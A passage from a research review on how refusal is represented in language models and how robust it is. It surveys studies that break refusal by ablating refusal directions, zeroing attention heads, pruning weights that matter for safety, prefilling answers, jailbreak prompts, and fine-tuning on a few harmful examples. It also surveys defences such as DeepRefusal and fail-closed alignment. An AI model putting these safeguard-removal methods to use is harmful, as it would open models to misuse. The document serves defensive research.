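In another test, removing the safety direction eliminated nearly all refusals on safety grounds but left 30% to 50% of the other kinds. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, where the same direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals. In both tests, some refusals remained when only one category's direction was targeted, but it is unclear how much the safety direction affects refusal.

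Joad and colleagues found further signs of a common core using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. A small group of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while a larger group was specific to particular topics or styles. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that suppressing the features common to different kinds of harm blocked refusal, even though other features upstream detect the harm. Several harm-detecting features can therefore feed into one shared group that refusal depends on.

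### Two directions that do not replace each other

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) separated two directions in Gemma 2 9B that are about 75° apart. One distinguishes harmful requests from neutral ones, and the other picks out questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt.

The team ablated features aligned with each direction in turn. Before ablation, the model refused every harmful request and every question about itself. Ablating the first group reduced refusal of harmful requests to 55% but left refusal of questions about the model at 100%. Ablating the second group reduced refusal of questions about the model to 35% but left refusal of harmful requests at 95%. Neither direction made up for the loss of the other, so having both did not provide redundancy for either kind of refusal.

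Losing a formal refusal did not always mean getting an answer. A language model judged whether each response was a formal refusal, a deflection (which changes the subject or the framing) or neither:

| Prompts and condition | Formal refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model, intact | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Questions about the model, second group ablated | 40% | 50% | 10% |
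| Harmful requests, intact | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, first group ablated | 70% | 5% | 25% |

Most of the lost refusals on questions about the model became deflections, while most of those on harmful requests became neither refusals nor deflections. A larger share of the lost refusals on harmful requests became deflections when the team ablated features near the end of the network. Each row is based on only about 20 prompts, and the judge gave 70% where a phrase-matching test gave 55% for the same ablation.

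The harmful-content direction also affected the wording of refusals. When the team added it to questions about the model, the model still usually refused, but its use of words and phrases about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. A second direction that mainly changes how a model refuses is a poor backup for the decision to refuse.

Refusal seems to need some individual features together, as an AND gate needs all its inputs, rather than using them as backups for one another. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) found that silencing any one of several safety features could make refusal collapse. Returning one feature to its normal level restored refusal in only 27 of 182 cases in a small Gemma model. However, the restoration test acted on a single layer, so it could have missed interactions across layers.

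Chu and colleagues saw the opposite asymmetry in detection heads, where inserting the harmful signal had more effect than removing it. Both findings could be right if a model has several ways of detecting harm but needs each of a few later features to turn that detection into a refusal.

Refusal may also have backup features. Joad and colleagues mention work by Prakash and others that found "hydra" features, which stay dormant until earlier refusal features are suppressed. Such features would give real redundancy if they could produce a refusal without the shared core.

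Evidence from model weights is harder to interpret. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used two methods to select the 1% of weights most relevant to refusal. The two selections shared only 3% to 6% of their combined weights, yet either was enough to install refusal in a model. The study calls this redundancy and links it to several independent directions. But even if refusal can be built in many ways, a finished model may contain only one of them, and different sets of weights could all write to the same direction.

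### How training shapes the geometry

Adversarial training exposes a model to disturbances chosen to make it fail and trains it to behave well anyway. The disturbances alter the vectors that represent the input tokens in embedding-space training, and activations inside the network in latent adversarial training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained in each way with the ordinary Llama-2-7b-chat.

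For each version, they took the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts and calculated how much of the variance lay along the main axes. They then removed each version's own refusal direction and counted the harmful requests it still refused:

| Version | Variance on first axis | Variance on second axis | Refusal after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 49% | 5% | 20% |
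| Embedding-space training | 44% | 5% | 38% |
| Latent training | 54% | 20% | 17% |

Latent training concentrated refusal, although the team had expected it to spread refusal out. About 74% of the variance lay on two axes, compared with 54% in the ordinary model. The second axis became much more prominent but did not act as a backup, since removing one direction was at least as damaging as before.

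The difference between 17% and 20% could be chance, but the advantage of embedding-space training is clear. Geometry explains only part of that advantage, because the model trained this way had nearly the same variance pattern as the ordinary one. The latently trained model resisted better when the team removed a direction taken from the ordinary model. But removing the latently trained model's own direction did the most damage in all three versions. Testing a safeguard only with directions from other models could therefore make it look stronger than it is.

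Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an explanation for why refusal becomes so concentrated in the first place. Many training examples begin their refusals with the same token, such as "I". For an example $i$ whose refusal begins with token $r_i$, the gradient of the loss on that token with respect to the final activation is

$$g_i = Wp_i - w_{r_i},$$

where $w_{r_i}$ is the token's unembedding vector and $Wp_i$ is the average unembedding vector under the model's current predictions. If every refusal begins with "I", every gradient contains the same $-w_{\text{I}}$, and training pushes the activations for very different harmful requests in a common direction.

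Labunets measured concentration by stable rank, which for a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ is

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank is 1 when everything lies along one direction and $k$ when $k$ directions are equally strong. For the matrix that records the opening token of each training refusal, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. If 80% of refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1.25, and if eight openings are equally common, it is 8. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the stable rank of the refusal activations was only about 1 to 3.

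To test whether varied openings spread refusal across more directions, Labunets fine-tuned copies of this model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the time. Copies trained with more varied openings had refusal activations with a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction reduced their refusals less.

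Spreading a signal over more dimensions makes any one direction a smaller part of it, so removing one direction should have a weaker effect. This does not show that the rest of the signal could survive removing several directions. Labunets did not test that and considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

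## Training refusal to survive the loss of a part

Labunets spread refusal over more directions by varying the opening words of refusals. Other researchers have tried to build redundancy more directly, by disabling part of a model during safety training so that the model must learn to refuse without it. Attention head dropout switches off random heads. DeepRefusal erases the refusal direction at random places in the network, and fail-closed alignment finds one refusal direction after another and erases them all.

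### Dropping heads at random

Huang and colleagues first measured how concentrated refusal was in four chat models: Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen and Qwen-2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored head $h$ on a harmful prompt $q$ by how much of its output lay along the refusal direction $r$:

$$s_h^{(q)} = \frac{\bigl|O_h^{(q)}\cdot r\bigr|}{\lVert r\rVert},$$

where $O_h^{(q)}$ is the head's output at the last token of the prompt. For each of 50 prompts they zeroed the highest-scoring heads, and another language model judged whether the answers were harmful. Zeroing a moderate number of heads, out of about a thousand, made harmful answers much more common. Most of these heads were in the middle and later layers, unlike the early head that Zhou and colleagues had disrupted in Llama-2.

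The absolute value in the score is a weakness because it ranks a head that writes strongly against refusal as high as one that writes strongly for it. The zeroed set may therefore have included heads that suppress refusal.

The team also scored heads on jailbreak prompts, which disguise or surround a harmful request to get the model to answer it. The top eight heads' combined score was consistently lower than on the plain requests, and different attacks weakened different heads.

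To spread refusal over more heads, the team fine-tuned the models with dropout applied to whole heads. Models can develop self-repair without dropout, as the Chinchilla results showed, but dropout is a natural way to encourage redundancy on purpose. On a harmful training prompt, each head in every layer has a 50% chance of being off, and the outputs of the remaining heads double to keep the average signal the same. On harmless prompts all the heads stay on. With $\beta$ as the dropout rate, the objective is

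$$\min_\theta\; 0.2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\bigl[-\log \pi_{\theta,\,\beta=0.5}(y\mid x)\bigr] + 0.8\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\bigl[-\log \pi_{\theta,\,\beta=0}(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

The original model generated the target answers $y$ by responding to 256 harmful instructions and a set of ordinary ones. The dropout rate is high because refusal was already concentrated in the models before this training began. Lower rates led to overfitting and a noticeable loss of general ability.

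The toy model refuses when a score exceeds 5. If one head supplies all 10 points, dropout removes the whole signal half the time, so refusal fails in half of the training steps. If ten heads supply 1 point each, every surviving head adds 2, so refusal fails only when two or fewer survive, which happens in 56 of the 1,024 possible patterns, or 5.5% of the time. Training that penalises failed refusals will therefore favour spreading the signal across heads.

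After training, the team computed a new refusal direction for each model and repeated the ablations. Harmful answers now increased much more gradually as they zeroed more heads. Jailbreak prompts also worked far less often. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after training:

| Model | Genetic search | Hierarchical genetic search | Optimised suffix | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
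| Llama-2 | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen-2 | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

Qwen-2 remained the most vulnerable, and 21% of its answers were harmful under one attack. General ability fell only slightly. Llama-3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 65.0% to 63.8%, and the largest drop across seven tests was 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on school science questions. The rate at which models refused harmless requests that look dangerous also changed little, rising from 79% to 81% for Llama-2 and falling slightly for the other three models.

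The flatter ablation curve is consistent with greater redundancy among heads, but it could have other causes. Dropout is not applied to the MLP layers, so training may have shifted some of the computation there. Zeroing heads would then do less damage even if the heads were no more redundant. Incoherent answers can also be mistaken for safe ones. When the team zeroed about a fifth of the original Qwen model's heads, 46% of its answers began by claiming not to understand the request. The team does not report this figure for the trained models.

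Head dropout also does not train a model to use more than one refusal direction, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether the model still refuses after losing its refusal direction.

### Erasing the refusal direction at random

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes an earlier method, ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests while its refusal direction is missing. The trainer recomputes the direction every few steps because the weights keep changing. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced DeepRefusal, which instead computes one direction before training and erases it only some of the time.

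Let $\hat r$ be that direction, scaled to length 1, and $h_t^{(l)}$ the activation at layer $l$ and token position $t$. DeepRefusal replaces it with

$$\tilde h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l)} - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\;\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h_t^{(l)},$$

where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. With $p = 0.5$, any one place in the network loses the direction a quarter of the time. The model therefore meets many different patterns of partial damage and has to produce a refusal from whatever is left.

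The method also trains on answers that have started badly. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. This leaves models open to "prefilling", in which someone else supplies a compliant opening and the model continues from there. In some of DeepRefusal's training examples, a harmful answer $y'$ to a harmful request $x'$ has already run for $k$ tokens, between 20 and 25, and the model must switch to a refusal $y$. The objective is

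$$\min_\theta\; 0.2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x', y'_{\le k};\tilde h)\bigr] + 0.8\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x;\tilde h)\bigr],$$

where the second term covers ordinary refusals and answers to harmless requests.

Xie and colleagues tested the trained models by erasing a refusal direction throughout the network. They tried both the original model's direction and one recomputed from the trained model. In Llama-3, erasing the recomputed direction had a success rate of 92.5% before training and 0.2% after. In Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 78.9% to 0%.

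After training, erasing the original refusal direction in Llama-2 had no effect, but erasing the new one still produced harmful answers to 36.9% of requests. Training had partly moved refusal from one direction to another. Moving refusal alone protects the model from an attacker who uses the old direction, but does not make it more redundant.

The team's tests of different values of $p$ on Llama-3 show the same distinction. All the models in this table had the same training data, and the figures are percentages:

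| $p$ | Attack success, original direction erased | Attack success, fresh direction erased | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

At $p = 0.3$, removing the original direction barely weakened refusal, but removing the new one weakened it almost as much as removing the original had before. Refusal survived the loss of either direction only at $p = 0.5$ and above. This robustness came with more refusals of harmless requests, and at $p = 1$ the model refused nearly half of a test set chosen to provoke such mistakes.

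The row for $p = 0$ is a proper control because it has the extra safety data without the erasing. It shows that the erasing produced the resistance to direction removal in this model. The data provided most of the protection against prefilling, which succeeded 3% of the time at $p = 0$, compared with 83% after refusal training without harmful openings. Optimised suffixes still succeeded 50% of the time with only the harmful openings and 50% with only the erasing, but only 2% with both.

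DeepRefusal's resistance to prompt attacks varied by model. An attack that hides requests in computer code succeeded 0.2% of the time in Llama-3 but 73.5% in a Mistral model, down from an original 86.5%.

### Fail-closed alignment

Coalson and Hong (2026) argue in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that refusal in current models "fails open", a term from engineering. A firewall fails open if it lets all traffic through when it crashes, and fails closed if it blocks all traffic. Erasing the difference-in-means direction was enough to get harmful answers to between 60% and 92% of requests in four models, even though models may have cones of refusal directions. Six kinds of jailbreak prompt also weakened activity along that direction, by up to 83%.

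Coalson and Hong tested whether a weaker refusal signal causes jailbreaks to succeed or is only a side effect of whatever does. They used a Gemma 2 model that had received extra refusal training but still answered 82% of harmful requests when an attack reversed their word order. The attack cut activity along the model's refusal direction by 96%. Restoring that activity while the model wrote its answer reduced the success rate to 0%, whereas adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%, so in this case the loss of activity along one direction caused the failure.

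Their training method repeats three steps, usually ten times:

1. Search by gradient descent for a direction $r_k$ that makes the current model refuse when added and comply when erased. This is the search that Wollschläger and colleagues used to find refusal cones.
2. Erase $r_k$ and every direction found in earlier rounds. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning $r_1,\dots,r_k$, each activation $h$ becomes $h - Q_kQ_k^{\top}h$.
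3. Fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests with all those directions missing.

The loss in the third step is

$$-\sum_t \log f_\theta\bigl(y_t\mid x,y_{<t};\,Q_k\bigr)\;+\;\lambda\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(f_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\Vert\, f_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr).$$

The first sum runs over refusals of harmful requests, with the directions erased at every layer and position. The second covers harmless requests, with nothing erased, and penalises any departure from the original model $f_{\theta_0}$. Like Huang and colleagues, Coalson and Hong used the original model's answers as targets. When they used ready-made answers from another source, the method gave less protection and the trained model refused more harmless requests.

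Unlike previous methods, this one keeps the earlier directions erased, so the model can't go back to an older direction when it loses the latest one. It has to refuse in some way that none of the erased directions captures.

### Ten directions removed together

Coalson and Hong tested the result on Llama-3-8B, the model with the lowest attack success after training. For comparison, they trained a variant that erased only the newest direction in each round. They then ran the addition and removal tests on both models, using 200 harmless and 200 harmful requests.

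Adding the directions one at a time barely distinguished the two models. In the full version, five of the ten directions reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 80%, and three reduced it to below 10%. In the variant, five reduced it to below 80% and one to below 10%. Both models therefore had several directions that could cause a refusal.

As the researchers erased the learned directions one by one, without restoring any, attack success in the variant rose steadily from 0% to 97%. In the full version, it was only 1% with all ten erased.

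This is functional redundancy, because the model has at least two routes to refusal. Some of the ten directions can cause refusal alone, and refusal also survives without any of the ten. The variant has many directions but no second route outside them. Its steady decline resembles that of an ADDER gate, in which each input supplies part of the signal. The full version behaves like an OR gate between the learned directions and whatever else in the model can produce refusal.

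The test does not show that the ten directions can compensate for one another, because the remaining mechanism might produce the refusals by itself whenever any of them is missing. The later rounds of training also trained the model to refuse with the learned directions removed, so the 1% figure mainly shows that this training generalized to new requests.

A harder test is to search the finished model for a new direction and erase it. In Llama-3-8B, erasing a direction found by gradient descent raised attack success to 17%. This was far more than erasing all ten old directions did, but well below the 93% that the same method reached in the original model. Erasing a new difference-in-means direction had no effect. In two Gemma 2 models, erasing either kind of direction never raised the rate above 1.5%.

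The first five directions were active on harmful requests, with an average cosine similarity to the model's activations of 0.07 to 0.08, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless ones. The last five had a similarity of about zero. Coalson and Hong suggest that the model learned in the later rounds to encode refusal in a non-linear way that no single direction can capture.

Some of the inactive directions might also be backups that become active only when the first five are missing. Coalson and Hong could not have detected these because they measured activity only in the undamaged model. Repeating the measurement with the first five directions erased would show whether any of the others become active. But even such backups could not explain the main result, because refusal survived when the last five were missing too, and it is unknown what produced refusal in that case.

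There is less evidence from other models. In the two Gemma models, four to six of the ten directions lowered compliance to below 80% when added, and seven or eight were more active on harmful than on harmless requests. Coalson and Hong do not report the ten-direction removal test for these models.

They also silenced neurons that seemed to matter for safety but not for general ability. Three of the four original models gave harmful answers to at least 85% of requests before their general accuracy had dropped by 8%. After fail-closed training, accuracy had dropped by about 19% by the time harmful answers reached that level. This suggests that the training also made refusal less dependent on a few specialised neurons.

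### What the jailbreak results add

Most of Coalson and Hong's evaluation concerns prompts. They compared fail-closed alignment with four other defences on five models, using six kinds of jailbreak. Two of the rivals are the embedding-space and latent forms of adversarial training. Augmented refusal training, based on Qi and colleagues' recipe, teaches a model to recover from a harmful opening. The percentages below are averages over the models tested:

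| Defence | Success of six jailbreaks, five models | Success after erasing one direction, four models | Harmless but suspicious requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 75.4 | 92.4 |
| Augmented refusal training | 11.1 | 12.1 | 58.8 |
| Embedding-space adversarial training | 4.5 | 5.5 | 46.4 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 11.8 | 59.6 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1 | 22.4 | 61.2 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6 | 2.5 | 79.6 |

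Fail-closed alignment had the lowest jailbreak success rate, but its lead over latent adversarial training was only 0.44 percentage points and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). Its leads over the other three methods were significant. These tests account for the choice of prompts but not for chance differences between training runs, which could easily matter with a gap this small.

The latent adversarial training row shows why jailbreak resistance should not be treated as a measure of redundancy. Models trained with that method resisted jailbreak prompts nearly as well as those trained with fail-closed alignment, but erasing a single direction broke their refusal nine times as often. In Llama-2, Abbas and colleagues found that latent training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, and that the same layer remained the most effective place to remove it. A model can apparently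 learn to keep its one refusal mechanism active under many kinds of attack without acquiring a second.

Averages also hide some large failures. After fail-closed training, an attack that reverses the order of words still worked on 21.5% of requests in Gemma2-9B, although DeepRefusal and latent adversarial training both reduced its success rate to 0%. Fail-closed alignment did best against an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, which succeeded at most 4% of the time on any model.

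Prefilling, which supplies the start of the model's answer, exposed a bigger gap. Llama-3-8B refused 99% of requests with ten directions removed, but it gave harmful answers at least 83.5% of the time when the first 5 to 25 tokens were supplied. The rate was 5.5% or lower in both Gemma 2 models and a Qwen model. Llama-3's several routes to refusal may all depend on a decision at the start of the answer, in which case a bad start disables them together. Coalson and Hong had not trained the models on such openings and think some models may need that training.

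The effect of fail-closed training on over-refusal varied widely between models. Llama-2 answered 72% of the harmless but suspicious requests before the training and 46% after it, and Gemma2-9B fell from 100% to 76%. Llama-3 fell by only six points, and the Qwen model rose by two. The test used just 50 such requests. They came from the same collection as 200 of the training examples, so the defence may look better here than it would on unfamiliar requests.

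On the newer Granite-4.1-8B, DeepRefusal let through 0.7% of jailbreaks and fail-closed alignment let through 1.9%. However, DeepRefusal answered only 38% of the harmless requests, while fail-closed alignment answered all of them.

### Redundancy or more safety training

All three defences also give a model more refusal training, which alone might explain some of the improvement. Huang and colleagues don't report results for a model given the same fine-tuning without head dropout, so we can't tell whether the dropout contributed much to the near-zero attack success rates.

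Coalson and Hong's variant with one direction erased at a time is a better control, because it used the same data and number of rounds as the full method. On Gemma2-2B, full fail-closed training reduced the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 54.8% to 1.2% within seven rounds. The variant's rate was five times as high, or roughly 6%, so most of the improvement on jailbreaks did not require keeping the earlier directions erased. Keeping them erased made a much bigger difference in the removal test, where the rate was 1% for the full method and 97% for the variant.

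Ordinary training, which doesn't erase directions, may also do much to protect refusal when a direction is erased later. On Llama-3-8B, Coalson and Hong found that after augmented refusal training, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when they erased the difference-in-means direction and 16% of the time when they erased one found by gradient descent. Fail-closed alignment, which erases directions during training, had practically the same rates, 0% and 17%. It had a clear advantage only on other models, above all Gemma2-9B, where augmented refusal training left the two rates at 42.5% and 22.5%.

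Xie and colleagues got a very different result from the same kind of training on the same model: erasing a fresh direction after augmented refusal training succeeded 77.7% of the time. The two teams also disagree about DeepRefusal. Xie and colleagues found success rates of 0.2% on Llama-3 and 36.9% on Llama-2, while Coalson and Hong found 16% on Llama-3 and 1% on Llama-2. The teams used different test requests, and their training data for the refusal baseline may also have differed. Until someone tests these defences under one protocol, comparisons within each study are more reliable than the exact percentages.

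Labunets's results with varied refusal openings suggest that training data could account for part of these differences. Labunets also compared published checkpoints of a small OLMo 2 model from successive training stages. Removing the refusal direction weakened refusal much less after the first stage of instruction training than after later stages, even though the intact model refused nearly all the harmful test requests at every stage. The stages differed in both data and method, so the cause is unclear, but ordinary training choices can evidently change how fragile refusal is.

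A broader comparison casts doubt on erasing a single direction during training as a defence. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained seven defences on eight models and recomputed the refusal direction after training. The seven included ReFAT but none of the three defences discussed here. On their overall score, which combines resistance to attack, answer quality and retained knowledge, ReFAT averaged 0.391, below the undefended models' 0.469. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, erasing the recomputed direction was almost as harmful with ReFAT as without it. Brugere and colleagues conclude that this kind of robustness is tied to the particular direction used in training.

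They were promoting their own rival defence, and ReFAT may be hard to reproduce. Coalson and Hong left it out because it had no official code and they could not reliably match its published results. But Xie and colleagues saw the same weakness when they tried recomputing the refusal direction during DeepRefusal's training. Attacks that erased a newly computed direction from that version succeeded 75.8% of the time. When the direction is recomputed during training, the model can respond by moving its refusal again. Fail-closed alignment also recomputes the direction in each round, but it keeps the old directions erased, so the model cannot move its refusal back to them.

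None of the three defences has been tested against harmful fine-tuning, in which someone continues training a model on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude it from their work, as do Brugere and colleagues. Huang and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts and zeroed heads, while Coalson and Hong tested prompts, supplied openings, erased directions and silenced neurons. In all these tests, the surviving parts of the model kept the weights that the defence had given them.

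## Fine-tuning, tampering and the limits of redundancy

Fine-tuning can change the weights of a main mechanism, its backups and everything connected to them. How much the backups slow fine-tuning down depends on how their signals combine. In the toy model where ten heads each add a point to a refusal score, spreading refusal over more heads makes it quicker to train away.

Mechanisms that can each produce a refusal alone behave differently. Suppose a model has $N$ of them, mechanism $i$ fires with probability $p_i$ independently of the others, and the model complies only if none fires. Fine-tuning on compliant answers then minimises

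$$-\log P(\text{comply}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log(1-p_i).$$

The loss has a separate term for each mechanism, so every training step weakens all of them.

Redundancy still helps, because each mechanism has to become weaker than a single one would. To reach 90% compliance, a lone mechanism must fire at most 10% of the time, but ten mechanisms must each fire at most about 1% of the time. If $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-a_i})$, the slope of the loss with respect to $a_i$ is $p_i$, so plain gradient descent weakens a mechanism slowly once it rarely fires. Starting from $p_i = 0.9$, plain gradient descent on the $a_i$ takes about 7.6 times as long with ten mechanisms as with one. But Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, enlarges the steps for weights with small gradients. If it moved every $a_i$ at the same constant speed, ten mechanisms would take only 1.5 times as long as one.

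Redundancy could therefore force an attacker to use more data or steps, though perhaps not many more. The calculation also leaves out the toy model's shortcut, a single later change that overrides every refusal signal.

### Refusal lost in ordinary fine-tuning

Refusal can disappear after very little training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-chat and then gave them 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5. After fine-tuning on ten explicitly harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed nearly any harmful instruction.

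Ordinary training data also weakened refusal. The table gives harmfulness rates before and after one pass through three public data sets. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

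The team suggested that the models had lost some of the effects of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against refusal. Mixing examples of refusal into the Alpaca data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 21.8% with 250 such examples and 22.1% with 1,000.

Fine-tuning on some harmless examples damages safety much more than fine-tuning on others. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which He et al. picked 100 benign examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Fine-tuning on these raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The direction in which an example pushes the weights evidently matters more than whether it mentions anything harmful.

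### Weights that matter only for safety

One possible explanation for this fragility is that refusal depends on very few weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for such weights in the Llama 2 chat models in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. Because a model also needs many of its refusal weights to understand and write text, the team scored every weight twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary ones. One of their scoring methods was the gradient score that Michel and colleagues used to prune whole heads, applied to single weights. They classed a weight as safety-critical if it scored high on refusals but not on ordinary answers.

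Without the subtraction, removing the weights with the highest safety scores stopped the 7-billion-parameter model from refusing, but also lowered its average accuracy on six general tests from 0.58 to about 0.35, roughly what guessing would give. With the subtraction, removing less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. A second method removed directions from each weight matrix instead of single weights, and needed to remove fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions, or about 2.5%.

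A fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.5 would remove more than a third of the model's margin over guessing, though Wei and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild. Their best evidence for a separate safety region comes from the second method, which in one case raised the attack success rate to 71% under normal prompting and left accuracy at 0.58.

Wei and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads. For more than half of the heads, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet pruning the most accurate heads weakened refusal less than removing the selected weights did, at the same level of general accuracy. Hundreds of heads therefore carry information about harm, but this redundancy does not guarantee robust refusal, which can fail when 3% of the weights are removed.

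If so few weights sustain refusal, protecting them during fine-tuning might preserve it. To test this, the team froze an increasing share of the model's weights, starting with those most important for safety, and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary Alpaca examples. The attack success rates were:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
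| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

These rates are much higher than the 16% that Qi and colleagues reported for the same model and data set, partly because they count any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, while the 16% includes only answers with the worst possible score.

Freezing helped with ten examples but made almost no difference with 50 or more. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. Their result shows that changing the other weights is enough to stop refusal, but those changes need not form a new circuit. The frozen weights still depend on signals from trainable ones, and those signals might no longer carry the information that a request is harmful. Later layers might also override a refusal signal that the frozen weights still produce. All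 three explanations would give the same results in this table.

### Freezing layers moves the damage

Other experiments froze whole layers. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), ten training examples were enough to raise Llama-2-7b-chat's jailbreak rate to 99.8%. Freezing the bottom three layers lowered it to 79.6%, and freezing the bottom six lowered it to 1.15%. This defence may not hold with more training data, since freezing helped in Wei and colleagues' experiments only with ten examples.

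*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach with up to 100 harmful examples on six chat models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families. After 100 examples, the models refused at most 6% of harmful requests. A classifier trained on each intact model's activations still tended to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones in the damaged model, so the models had not lost the ability to recognise harm. Base models without safety training separated the prompts almost as well. This agrees with the attention-weight swap in Llama 2, which suggested that models learn to recognise harm mainly during pretraining.

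To find where refusal failed, the team ran the intact and damaged versions of a model on the same text. Testing one layer at a time, they replaced the damaged model's whole internal state at that layer with the intact model's. This had little effect in the early layers, but from a certain depth onward, about halfway through the network in Llama-3.1-8B, it made the damaged model refuse again. The layers above that depth had also changed during fine-tuning, but they could still produce a refusal when given an undamaged state.

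This suggested freezing every layer up to that depth as a defence. The team froze those layers, 18 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and repeated the fine-tuning on the rest. With 100 harmful examples, refusal rates still fell from between 91% and 100% to between 0% and 3% across all six models. Freezing the layers that an earlier study had identified as carrying safety worked no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

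When the team repeated the side-by-side test on Llama-3.1-8B, refusal returned in the last five layers instead of the middle of the network. As the team froze more layers, the total weight change fell to 55% of its original value, but the average change in each trainable part grew by 57%.

This result clarifies what Wei and colleagues' table left open. In Llama, unrestricted fine-tuning damaged refusal mainly in the lower half of the network, and the upper half could still refuse when given a healthy state. With the lower half frozen, the upper half always received a healthy state but learned not to refuse. Fine-tuning could thus disable refusal in at least two ways, and blocking one did not prevent the other. A model's resistance depends on the number of ways to break refusal as well as the number of ways to produce it.

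Freezing did reduce the share of answers that a separate safety classifier rated as unsafe in all six models. In OLMo-2-13B, that share fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. Across the six models, the share of answers that were neither refusals nor unsafe rose from 7% to 30%, and two-thirds of these answers contained a legal or ethical warning. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network had almost none of this effect.

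Freezing the lower layers also delayed the loss of refusal. Llama-3.1-8B still refused after ten harmful examples but not after 25. When 5% of a mixed training set was harmful, the model kept refusing 74% to 92% of harmful requests and still learned its new task. At 15% it refused only 8% to 14%. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing protects customers whose data accidentally contain a few harmful examples, but doesn't protect a model from a user who can choose how many to include.

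Accidental damage is a more realistic target for such methods. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) rewrites a model's weights as a set of coefficients and freezes some of them during training on school maths problems. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the average attack success rate was 6.8% with 1% of the coefficients frozen and 5.1% with half frozen. Maths accuracy was also similar, at 38.8% and 37.8%. Either a few coefficients matter much more than the rest, or training on maths problems does little harm to refusal.

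### Following the refusal direction

A trainer can track the refusal direction instead of freezing weights. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that this direction drifts during instruction fine-tuning and identified the drift as a main cause of lost safety. Its method of constraining the drift reduced the safety loss while preserving what the model gained on its new task.

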